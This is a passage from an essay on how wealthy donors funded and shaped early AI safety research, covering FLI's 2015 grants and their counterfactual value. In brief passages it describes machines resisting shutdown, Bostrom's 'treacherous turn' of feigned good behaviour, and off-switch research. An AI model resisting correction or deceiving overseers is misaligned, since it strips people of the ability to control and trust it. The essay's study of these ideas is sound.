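According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, 60 times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Applying for money takes little commitment, but the number is still surprisingly high for a subject that many researchers had been embarrassed to discuss. About one in eight applicants won a grant, and FLI awarded less than 7 per cent of the money requested.

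FLI announced a total of about $7 million in awards, reported $7.1 million in its annual report, and now gives $6.5 million on its page *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. They comprise 32 research projects, one research centre, and four grants for conferences and education. The table shows nine of these awards.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
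|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy and strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Giving AI systems the right values | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Learning people's values from their behaviour | $227,212 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | AI that copes with situations its designers did not foresee | $200,000 |
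| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Threats from AI to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic effects of AI | $76,318 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive | $49,310 |

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes the winners' plans. Evans proposed methods for inferring what people want from their choices that allow for procrastination, impulse and bad planning. Existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them, so a person who kept putting off a tax return would appear not to want it finished. Fallenstein's group planned to build simple mathematical models of a "corrigible" agent, one that lets its programmers fix mistakes in its goals. Such an agent is hard to design because a machine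 that pursues a goal normally has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Dietterich pointed out that AI systems dealt with uncertainty by giving a probability to each outcome on a list, and could go badly wrong when something happened that was not on the list. He wanted systems that would first rule out unsafe actions, and ask a person for help if necessary, before trying to get the best result.

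Judging by the titles and summaries, about a dozen of the 37 projects dealt directly with AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2015. They received a little under half of the money, and half of that share went to Bostrom's centre. Most of the others studied nearer-term problems, which the rules allowed if solving them might be a first step towards solving long-term ones. So the competition is better evidence that researchers would work on making AI reliable than that they accepted the case for AI risk.

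The largest award also went to people who already took AI risk seriously. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts the grant at £1 million, shared between FHI and CSER, and predicts that it will make FHI, by then ten years old, the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that holds donors' money and makes the grants they recommend, paid the grants from a fund that FLI advised. This probably explains part of the gap between Musk's pledge and the gifts in FLI's tax returns. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, 89 per cent of it on research grants, but its tax return for that year shows only $2.11 million in gifts. Some of Musk's money may therefore never have been recorded in FLI's accounts, in which case the gap is weak evidence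 of how much of the pledge he had paid.

### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Howie Lempel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei's help. They concluded that with $6 million FLI would have to turn down a number of promising projects. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. FLI could also use the extra money for shorter projects, which got around the three-year rule.

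Open Philanthropy saw the grant as a way to build the field as well as to fund research. This was the field's first formal competition, and Open Philanthropy wanted the academics who applied to feel that they had spent their time well. A talented applicant who wrote 15 pages and got nothing might never return to the subject. The benefits of field-building are much harder to count than funded projects.

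The case for the grant depended on how many good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, which was hard for even a well-placed donor to judge. FLI polled the reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They blamed the discrepancy on FLI having to act both as a partner giving candid advice about the proposals and as a charity asking for a donation.

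In 2015 Open Philanthropy called it "very unlikely" that the competition would have funded the extra proposals without its grant. It also expected that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere if they had lost, but doubted that most would have. The first claim concerns only the 2015 round. FLI still had $4 million of Musk's pledge for later rounds, in which a project that just missed out in 2015 could have applied again.

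### What Open Philanthropy found in 2017

By the time of Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the projects had been running for a year and a half. About eight of the 37 had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. From their first-year reports, six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. The grantees knew FLI would use those reports to decide whether to renew their funding, so they had a good reason to describe their progress favorably.

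Open Philanthropy was now less sure that the eight projects had depended on its grant. It thought FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving the others less. It cited no new evidence, and may have been more willing to consider the possibility once it no longer had to justify a new grant. The later view seems more plausible, because cutting every award by about a tenth would have brought the total from $6.70 million to Musk's $6 million, though the three-year rule would have required deeper cuts. FLI had also already chosen to lower the average grant to fund more projects.

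The update also sorts many of the 37 awards by how useful they were and whether the work would have happened anyway. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of them particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Six awards were for policy and strategy work, at least some of which would probably have happened anyway. Eight went to people or organisations within effective altruism who would have been "somewhat likely" to do similar work without the awards. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme, both of which Open Philanthropy later supported directly. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth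 and had little confidence in these judgements.

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the competition. That is a little over one paper per project in 18 months, which is respectable given that most projects were small and had to hire people first. The workshop count means less because it includes workshops in which a grantee only took part. Open Philanthropy claimed little credit for the papers or workshops, since the competition would have gone ahead without it.

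Nobody seems to have published a systematic review of how all 37 projects turned out. Jacob Steinhardt, who had won a grant for a summer programme, ran a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016 with the competition's support, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had been good for the field. AI Impacts, which had won one of the smaller awards, helped with the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Russell's Centre for Human-Compatible AI received about 16 times as much from Open Philanthropy in 2016 as he had won in the competition, but Karnofsky and his colleagues had interviewed Russell in early 2014, so they did not need the competition to discover him. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to run a further call for research proposals, so it presumably thought the method worth repeating.

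### How much each donor added

Open Philanthropy's categories allow a rough estimate of how many projects would have gone ahead without the competition, if phrases like "somewhat likely" are given numbers. If the categories do not overlap, the awards for policy, for groups within effective altruism and for the Center for Applied Rationality total 16, and one guess is that half of these would have gone ahead anyway. A lower guess, one in five, suits the other 21 awards because they include the nine that Open Philanthropy thought unlikely to happen otherwise. On these guesses, about 12 of the 37 projects, or a third, would have gone ahead without the competition.

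If Open Philanthropy had not made its grant and nothing else had changed, the competition would have lost the eight projects below the funding line. If people would have done a third of that work anyway, the grant added about five projects. Three quarters of the eight went fairly well, which suggests that the grant added about four good projects at roughly $300,000 each, twice the average cost of a research project in the competition.

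Without Musk there would have been no competition for Open Philanthropy to join, so none of the 37 awards would have been made, including the eight that depended on Open Philanthropy's money. If a third of the funded work would have happened anyway, Musk's gift added about 25 projects.

| | Open Philanthropy | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to this round | $1.19 million | Up to $6 million |
| Awards that depended on it | About 8 | 37 |
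| Work that would have happened anyway | About 3 projects | About 12 projects |
| Additional projects | About 5 | About 25 |
| Plausible range | 2 to 7 | 10 to 33 |
| Cost of each additional project | About $220,000 | About $240,000 |

The ranges are wide because they depend heavily on guesses about how many projects would have gone ahead without the competition. The low end is based on all 16 of the likelier projects and half of the others going ahead, and the high end on only a quarter of the 16 and none of the others.

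The two donors' additional projects add up to 30, but there are only 25 distinct projects, because Open Philanthropy's five needed both donors and are counted once for each. Two donors can therefore each truthfully claim the same project, so adding up each donor's additionality does not divide the credit for a joint project.

The cost per project is about the same for Musk and Open Philanthropy, but Musk's gift also produced 300 applications, the publicity, and whatever respectability the subject gained from having a peer-reviewed competition. Almost none of that depended on Open Philanthropy, which judged its own effect on these wider benefits to be "probably relatively small". However, Musk's figures are based on the assumption that nobody else would have held a similar competition later. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and could easily have afforded one. If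 it would have held one in 2017, Musk's gift only brought many of the 25 projects forward by two years.

Open Philanthropy also contributed people's time. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four eventually won. Open Philanthropy believed those ten would have failed without him, and so claimed most of the credit for the four awards. But the panel had a limited budget, and four extra winners would normally push out other projects, so Amodei probably changed which projects received money more than how many did. Lempel redesigned the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year rule. He thought the grant had been worth the money, but was less confident it had been worth the large amount of time he spent on it.

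### New research and new labels

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had anticipated this problem in *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of questions and answers for applicants. One question was whether an applicant could repackage an ordinary AI research programme to suit the competition. FLI called this "fishing for money" and promised to reject such proposals and to stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

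The rule was hard to enforce because reviewers could compare a proposal with the applicant's published work, but not with what the applicant would have done next. Some of FLI's other criteria also favoured people already doing similar work. It considered the project's feasibility and the applicants' qualifications, and asked how the project fitted into their current research. However, FLI said that applicants needed no earlier publications on the subject.

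Small grants made the problem worse. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The low budgets surprised it, even though it had written in 2015 about the pressure to ask for less. A professor who gets less than the cost of a student has to combine the grant with other money, so the resulting work is likely to resemble what that money was already funding.

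Some grantees said the competition had let them do something new. Dietterich, then president of the main American society for AI research, said his grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'". Francesca Rossi, another winner, who headed the main international AI conference, said the programme filled a gap in research funding. They may well have been right, but FLI published both remarks in its press announcement, where winners were unlikely to play down the value of the grants.

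Relabelled research can still help recognition. When a well-known professor calls a project on checking software "AI safety", students learn that the subject is respectable, even if the project has not changed. But the term also comes to mean less, and the number of safety papers rises without any more work on catastrophic risks. This is another reason to interpret the growth that Juric and colleagues found after 2015 with care.

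The eight grants inside effective altruism added less for the opposite reason. Their recipients cared so much about the problem that they would probably have worked on it without a grant. Money makes the most difference to people between these two groups, who want to work on the subject but can't afford to. The nine promising projects that Open Philanthropy thought would not otherwise have happened, about a quarter of the awards, come closest to fitting this description.

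### The American research agencies

Government agencies spend far more on computer science than any of the four patrons did, so the competition could have had a large effect by changing what those agencies asked researchers to study. Eight weeks after FLI announced the winners, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited research on AI systems that recognise their own limits and predict their own failures. It also invited research on ensuring that a system behaves as intended after people start using it, even if it modifies itself or meets a new situation. FLI's call had asked for very similar research.

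Open Philanthropy's explanation is that Russell had argued for including some language like FLI's, and that Hector Muñoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, had contacted him partly because of the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference. NSF's letter lists Muñoz-Avila as one of two contacts, which fits this account. But Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition had played any part. If the open letter was enough, Tallinn, who had paid for the conference (CSER 2015), deserves more of the credit than Musk.

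NSF's change was also modest. NSF said that it was not creating a new programme or holding a special competition, and that proposals would compete with all the others for the existing budget. It did not mention catastrophe or machines more intelligent than people. NSF had recognised that AI systems should be able to detect when they are failing, which many engineers with no interest in human extinction would also have wanted.

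The evidence for an effect on DARPA is weaker still. Open Philanthropy thought that the agency's programme on explainable AI might be related to the interest and press coverage around the competition, but admitted that it had no specific information about a connection. The timing makes one possible, because DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and research began in 2017. But DARPA wanted to help people who use AI understand it and know when to trust it, and a military has clear reasons of its own to want that. A connection would be important because explainability contributed more than any other subject to the growth in safety papers after 2015. Without better evidence, the competition should not be credited with DARPA's programme.

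The patrons' role in later public funding is clearer. The NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for research on detecting and preventing unsafe behaviour in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a grant programme for alignment research in July 2025 and now has £27 million for it, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. By 2023, though, chatbots had made AI famous, and the agencies had many other reasons to take an interest.

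### Open Philanthropy as its own judge

Open Philanthropy was assessing its own grant, and FLI's staff reviewed both the 2015 page and the 2017 update before publication. Much of the update relies on the impressions of Dewey, who had helped run the competition he was assessing. It also praises the workshop of Steinhardt, who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Many of the people involved knew each other. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the 2015 page that five applicants had ties to FHI, Beckstead's former employer, and that the head of MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

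The verdict was less generous in places than one would expect from such a group. Open Philanthropy reported that its money had added little to the wider benefits, that some grantees would have done the work anyway, and that it had grown more worried about relabelling. It had no reason to invent any of this, and FLI had some reason to object to it. Its favourable opinions of the projects deserve less trust. It mostly avoided naming projects so as not to damage anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot check which six went well.

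The most useful evidence would be a comparison of what the winners and the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants did next. The fairest comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the funding line, since the panel ranked the finalists and those near the line were probably similar in quality. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because only about eight projects sit just above the line, and there may have been a real drop in quality there, since Open Philanthropy chose the size of its grant so that all the strongest proposals would be funded.

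Even a rough comparison of this kind would be better evidence than the guesses in the table above. Nobody appears to have made one. Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals, but anyone with FLI's list of applicants could look up what they have published since.

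## From funded organisations to wider recognition

The 2015 competition added perhaps 25 research projects, far too few to explain how AI risk moved from mailing lists to bestselling books. If the patrons changed what outsiders believed, they did so mostly through a yearly conference, hundreds of online essays, a book, an open letter and a research centre, all the work of their grantees and allies. It is possible to trace each of these from the gift to its audience and ask whether it needed the patrons' money and whether it changed any minds outside the small circle around the Singularity Institute and FHI.

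### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute held seven Summits between 2006 and 2012. Thiel's support probably mattered most to the first two, before the institute began charging for the event. A little-known charity might have struggled to launch a conference at Stanford without a famous backer, but by 2010 the Summits were bringing in enough money that they could probably have continued without him.

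People who attend a weekend event on superintelligent machines are usually interested already, so the Summit's speakers are a better place to look for changed minds than its audience. In 2007 the speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, neither of whom belonged to the institute's circle. Two years later, the textbook Norvig wrote with Russell cited Yudkowsky for the first time. Norvig may have found the reference through the Summit, but he could as easily have read Yudkowsky independently, or Russell may have added the citation.

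The 2007 Summit also gave the computer scientist Steve Omohundro an audience for an idea he already had. He argued that a machine with almost any goal would resist people who tried to switch it off, since it could not reach the goal once it was off. He published the argument the next year, and researchers at Berkeley were working on a solution in 2016.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, used the 2010 Summit to reach Thiel, whose venture fund became one of the company's first investors. The Summit helped Legg raise money to build AI, but he was already concerned about its risks and had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

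Some critics think contacts like this one were the circle's main effect. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now attacks it. Torres argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came directly out of a cluster of futurist ideas running from transhumanism to effective altruism, and that without those ideas almost nobody would be talking about general AI today. If so, the Summits contributed to recognition very indirectly, by helping to start companies whose products later frightened people. The founders surely held these ideas, but Hassabis and Legg had decided to build general AI before they met Thiel, and other investors were available, so the Summit may have saved them only a few months.

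### Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong

Yudkowsky had planned to recruit people through his writing well before he met Thiel. According to Timelines Wiki, he told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he meant to write a book about rationality to attract talented people. He eventually wrote a long run of essays between 2006 and 2009, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong.

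Most of the essays were about evidence, probability and common mistakes in reasoning, and AI came up only occasionally. The hope was that readers who had learned to follow an argument to an uncomfortable conclusion would be more willing to follow the argument about AI risk. The other topics also gave people with no interest in AI a reason to start reading.

The essays were cheap to fund. The institute's four full-time employees earned about $57,000 on average in 2011, and at that rate three years of Yudkowsky's time would have cost about $170,000. Thiel's known gifts up to 2009 would have covered that, but so would gifts from several other donors of the time. Without a salary, Yudkowsky would still have written, but he would have had to find other work and probably would not have written an essay a day for months.

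Of the five products, the essays have the clearest record of persuading strangers, including Tallinn and some of MIRI's other large donors. Several of those donors arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction, which was free to read and had no obvious connection with AI. The essays mostly won over programmers and mathematics students, and there is much less sign that they persuaded established AI researchers. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's style had put some of those researchers off.

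The essays also mattered more in the early years than later surveys suggest, because later recruits were less likely to have joined through LessWrong. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that LessWrong had clearly declined as a way into effective altruism. By then the careers charity 80,000 Hours was bringing in 17 per cent of newcomers, almost double its share over the movement's whole history.

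### Bostrom's book

*Superintelligence* reached people that LessWrong could not. Bostrom was an Oxford professor, Oxford University Press published the book, and it set out the argument in a form that academics could cite without embarrassment. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence barely limits what goals it might have, so a brilliant machine could care about something worthless. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because that is the best way to avoid interference, and stops behaving well once nobody can prevent it from doing so. If such a machine is possible, a long record of safe behaviour is very weak evidence that a machine will remain safe.

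Bostrom wrote the book at FHI, with support from James Martin's endowment and Oxford. None of the four patrons appears to have paid for it directly. They contributed indirectly through MIRI, since Bostrom thanked several people connected with it for their comments and discussed Yudkowsky's ideas at length. One of these was "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But Timelines Wiki dates Yudkowsky's paper on it to May 2004, more than a year before Thiel's first gift. Bostrom had published his own best-known example, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, by 2003.

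The main ideas were therefore available before FHI or Thiel's support existed. FHI gave Bostrom years to work on them without having to justify the subject to a philosophy department, and colleagues who took it seriously. He would very likely have written something about superintelligence anyway, but it is harder to say whether it would have been a 300-page book published just as deep learning was becoming famous.

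The book changed minds well outside the circle, partly because other people retold its argument. In early 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a long, funny account of superintelligence on his site Wait But Why, drawing on Bostrom and Kurzweil. No patron had paid him to write about AI. When Open Philanthropy later asked people how they had first met such ideas, half as many named Urban's blog as named Giving What We Can, an organisation that recruited donors. More people named a class at school or university than named Bostrom's own work, which may mean that readers usually came to the book already curious.

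FHI, the author's institute, then received a share of the 2015 awards, which Musk had helped to fund. In announcing the grant, the University of Oxford presented the institute's growth as following from the bestseller, and noted that both Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed the book. Press announcements tend to simplify such stories, but the book did come out a year before the grant.

### The Puerto Rico conference

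In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and people who had worried about AI risk for years. CSER, which helped organise the meeting, named Tallinn as the funder. Timelines Wiki says MIRI was also a co-organiser, but CSER's announcement does not mention it, so MIRI's part may have been small.

The conference needed Tallinn's money, or another donor's. GiveWell described FLI as an all-volunteer organisation and was impressed by how quickly it had arranged the meeting, but volunteers could not easily have paid for several dozen flights and hotel rooms in the Caribbean.

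The participants' work led to a paper on research priorities and an open letter supporting it. The paper covered nearer-term problems, such as the economic effects of AI and the law on autonomous vehicles, as well as the control of very capable systems. In its call for proposals soon afterwards, FLI described the new aim as a significant expansion of the field. It claimed that researchers had until then developed techniques that were neutral about what people used them for, and that they should now also follow the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hardly anyone could object to that principle, which helps to explain why so many people signed the letter.

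It is less clear that the Puerto Rico conference changed anybody's mind. Stuart Russell had published a warning about superintelligent machines in the spring of 2014, months before the conference, with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, one of whom, Max Tegmark, was a founder of FLI. DeepMind's founders also attended, and they were already familiar with the subject. The conference probably changed what people were willing to say. Karnofsky had found that AI researchers often kept quiet about the risk for fear of looking unserious. If many people privately think a question deserves attention but expect their colleagues to laugh at it, the silence can last for years. A meeting where a hundred well-known colleagues discuss the question openly may end that silence in a weekend, even without new arguments.

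This would make the conference very good value, since it drew on opinions people already held. It would also mean that Tallinn's gift did at least as much to reveal recognition of AI risk as to create it.

By paying for the conference, Tallinn let his own organisation decide who attended. Without him, researchers might still have issued a public statement on AI safety in 2015 or 2016. It could have grown out of the panel that the main American society for AI research convened in 2008, or out of Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford, which began only weeks before the conference. But most members of the 2008 panel were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and a purely academic meeting would probably not have given Bostrom's colleagues or MIRI's staff much of a hearing.

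Musk attended the conference and made his pledge within days, but he was hardly a newcomer whom the researchers there had won over. CSER announced the gift as coming from one of its own advisers. Musk had therefore lent his name to one organisation that Tallinn co-founded before he attended a conference that Tallinn paid for and gave money to another that Tallinn co-founded.

### Russell's centre at Berkeley

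The Centre for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016 under Russell, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller grants from FLI and the Leverhulme Trust. Its other founding researchers included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, two of Berkeley's leading roboticists, and computer scientists from Cornell and Michigan. They had successful careers in ordinary AI research, and their students would take jobs at other universities and in companies. A centre that employed only people from MIRI and FHI could not have had the same influence on the field.

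One of the group's first results was about whether a machine would let people switch it off. Omohundro had argued that machines would resist, and MIRI had tried to design one that would not. *The Off-Switch Game*, published in November 2016 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, including Russell, showed that a machine would have an incentive to leave the switch alone under certain conditions, which require it to be uncertain about what the person wants.

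Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing them 10. If the robot goes ahead at once, the expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it shows the owner the plan first and leaves the switch within reach, the owner will stop it whenever the plan is bad, so the expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the owner decide.

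The advantage of waiting depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the robot can expect 6 − 10*e* points from waiting, so waiting is worse than acting when *e* is above 0.4. A robot that is already certain of what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting, which is a problem for designers because machines usually become more certain as they learn.

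The paper cites Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI, so in this case a problem from the patrons' organisations had clearly reached a mainstream laboratory. The money mattered less than one might infer from the dates, because the same four researchers had posted the work it builds on in June 2016, two months before the centre opened. That earlier paper was about robots that learn a person's goals by working with that person. Russell had won one of FLI's awards the year before, which may have helped, but in the first edition of his textbook, published in 1995, he had already discussed what would happen if AI succeeded.

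Russell would almost certainly have worked on AI risk without Open Philanthropy's money. It more likely helped by supporting students, who need several years of funding before they can commit to a subject, and by providing a permanent place for visitors and new staff. Few doctoral students could have started and finished there by the end of 2017, so nearly all of that benefit came later.

### How one patron led to another

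The four patrons did not reach the same conclusion independently. Thiel helped to pay for the institute where Yudkowsky wrote his essays, the essays persuaded Tallinn, and Tallinn paid for the conference that immediately preceded Musk's pledge and settled Open Philanthropy's doubts. On this account, even Thiel's small gifts in 2006 might deserve some credit for everything that followed.

However, each added link in a chain of influence makes it less likely that the last step depended on the first. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Tallinn would not have become a donor without Thiel's support for the essays, a 50 per cent chance that the conference would not have happened without Tallinn, and a 50 per cent chance that Musk would not have given without the conference. If these chances are independent, the probability that Musk's gift depended on Thiel's is one in eight. Even at 80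 per cent for each link, it is about a half. The story sounds much more certain because it leaves out the other ways each person might have come to act.

People also moved between the two sides. GiveWell disclosed many connections when it explained Open Philanthropy's part in the 2015 competition, and the table combines some of these with ties that CSER and others reported.

| Person | Role among grantees | Role among funders |
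|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of CSER and FLI | Donor to MIRI and CSER; paid for the Puerto Rico conference |
| Elon Musk | Adviser to CSER | Funder of the 2015 competition, in which CSER shared the largest award |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Former executive director of MIRI | Research analyst at GiveWell |
| Nick Beckstead | FHI research associate; trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Took part in Open Philanthropy's decision on the grant |
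| Daniel Dewey | FHI research fellow who helped to run the competition | Later joined Open Philanthropy |
| Nate Soares | Executive director of MIRI | Housemate of two GiveWell analysts |

MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes the movement, had each submitted two proposals. Another applicant was a long-standing donor to GiveWell, and one was a friend of several GiveWell staff and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

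Such ties are normal in a very small field. In 2015 a funder hiring someone with experience of AI risk had perhaps a few dozen people to choose from, most of whom had worked at MIRI or FHI. Open Philanthropy also looks more entangled than the others partly because it published its connections, while Thiel and Musk published nothing similar. Even so, the ties make its 2016 grant to MIRI weaker evidence of acceptance by outsiders than the same grant from the Leverhulme Trust would have been. Open Philanthropy was an independent institution with its own history of scepticism, but it also employed MIRI's former director.

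Patronage helped to keep Yudkowsky writing, but his writing was also how MIRI, a small charity, found its patrons. His essays and fiction were free to read, yet MIRI credits Tallinn alone with giving almost ten times what I roughly estimate the essays cost to write. Timelines Wiki lists Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, among MIRI's donors in 2017, by which time many people in the technology industry had met its ideas online. MIRI's income and public interest in AI risk probably rose together, in part because the interest brought in income.

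### What people said had drawn them in

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 242 people in this kind of work what had brought them to it. Of these, 217 replied, an exceptionally high rate for a form that took most of them about three hours. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200, and many probably hoped to stay on good terms with the field's largest funder.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers deliberately limited the sample to people whose careers they thought would do an unusual amount of good over the long term. As a guide, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to a favourite charity to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Some of those chosen worked on AI risk, and others on dangerous diseases or on the growth of effective altruism itself. Open Philanthropy found that 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities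 and 68 per cent in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

Eli Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel asked the survey's respondents to name whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and then to rate 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose divided the credit as follows. The right-hand column uses only the answers about each person's few largest influences.

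| Influence | Share without individual people | Share with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60 to 70% | About 40% |
| Individual people, through direct contact | Not counted | About 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20 to 30% | About 15% |
| Local groups and discussion sites | 10 to 20% | About 10% |

FHI, Bostrom's works and Yudkowsky's works ranked among the top ten influences on many of the survey's measures, as did 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and OpenAI ranked near the top on some measures but much lower on others. Influences connected with Yudkowsky's circle drew negative comments more often than the rest.

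Open Philanthropy found that the highest-scoring of the 34 efforts got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than a tenth of the total. Rose and Zabel had thought that a few might be over a hundred times as influential as the others. The results make it less likely that any single gift was decisive for this group, since its members had usually come by several routes.

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second as an influence when respondents saw it on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Respondents may have flattered it when asked directly, because the survey was not anonymous to its staff. Or they may seldom think of the funder behind an organisation that helped them until somebody mentions it. Open Philanthropy could not tell how much respondents were crediting it for the work of other groups on the list that it had funded,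 and it advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking. The same problem applies to Thiel and Tallinn, because a reader persuaded by the essays in 2008 had no reason to know who was paying the author.

The survey provides some evidence about the years before 2018, mainly 2015 to 2017. Open Philanthropy found that respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas in a median year of 2015, typically when they were about 20. Around half had therefore encountered the ideas by the end of 2015, the year Musk and Open Philanthropy first gave, which was too early for those gifts to explain much of their interest. Friends and other personal contacts played some part in 36 per cent of first encounters, but no one person introduced more than two of the 217 respondents, so a few charismatic recruiters were not responsible for these introductions.

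The survey is nearly useless for the years of Thiel's gifts. Rose thought that most of the influences it captured occurred between 2015 and 2018, because Open Philanthropy had looked for people who had recently become prominent. The survey also included only people who had stayed in the field. Somebody who read LessWrong in 2009, disliked it and went into another field would not have received an invitation. Respondents credited an organisation or a book, but did not say whether it would have existed without a donor.

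### The ethnographers' account

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton studied the same community from a much more critical position. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy summarised their argument when Ahmed presented the work there. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, long-term thinking and the study of existential risk have merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge at the same time. They examined four places where this happens: careers advice and online forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

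Each of these supports the others. A student reads a forecast on a forum, takes careers advice from the same circle, joins a company or university, and posts research on the forum for the next student to read. Members can do much of this without outside approval. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

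Ahmed, who has studied the people involved, goes further in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. She says these ideas would not have reached public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from the community's own philanthropies, which is close to claiming that money created recognition.

However, her evidence is mostly about a later period. She told Hendrix that the group began the study in 2022 because of the money that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later jailed for fraud, was then pouring into the field. She described the result as almost a contemporary history. AI risk did not have hundreds of millions of dollars before 2018, by which time the whole field had spent perhaps $40 million. In the same podcast, she also attributed the later attention to many sceptics on the edges of the community becoming worried once they had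 seen what ChatGPT could do.

The mechanism she describes predates the large donations. LessWrong opened in 2009, 80,000 Hours began advising people on their careers in 2011, and AI Impacts was publishing forecasts by 2015. Timelines Wiki dates a MIRI forum for technical research to 2014. Only the prizes came late, and one of the first for alignment research, in November 2017, offered a few thousand dollars. Most of the community's institutions were therefore operating while it still had little money, and much of their work was unpaid. Large donors could later expand these institutions without having to create them.

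There are other reasons to read the study with care. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers after several had struggled to find a publisher. The editors blamed this difficulty on computer scientists' reluctance to discuss power. They may have been right, but reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to notice a weak argument. Ahmed clearly thinks the field's influence is harmful, while Open Philanthropy wanted that influence to grow and had its own reasons to believe that organisations and meetings matter. The two still reached similar conclusions about how people join the field, which is reassuring, although neither set out to measure what the patrons had added.

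Ahmed has since turned to interviews, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk in which she would present the first findings. Interviews could cover the early years if they included people who joined before 2015 and people who left. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used Bankman-Fried's grants to get out of teaching for a term, and thought of the money as just another grant, without looking into the beliefs behind it. Some of the people who won Musk's grants in 2015 may have felt the same way, which interviews could also test.

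## Other causes and fields that had wealthy patrons

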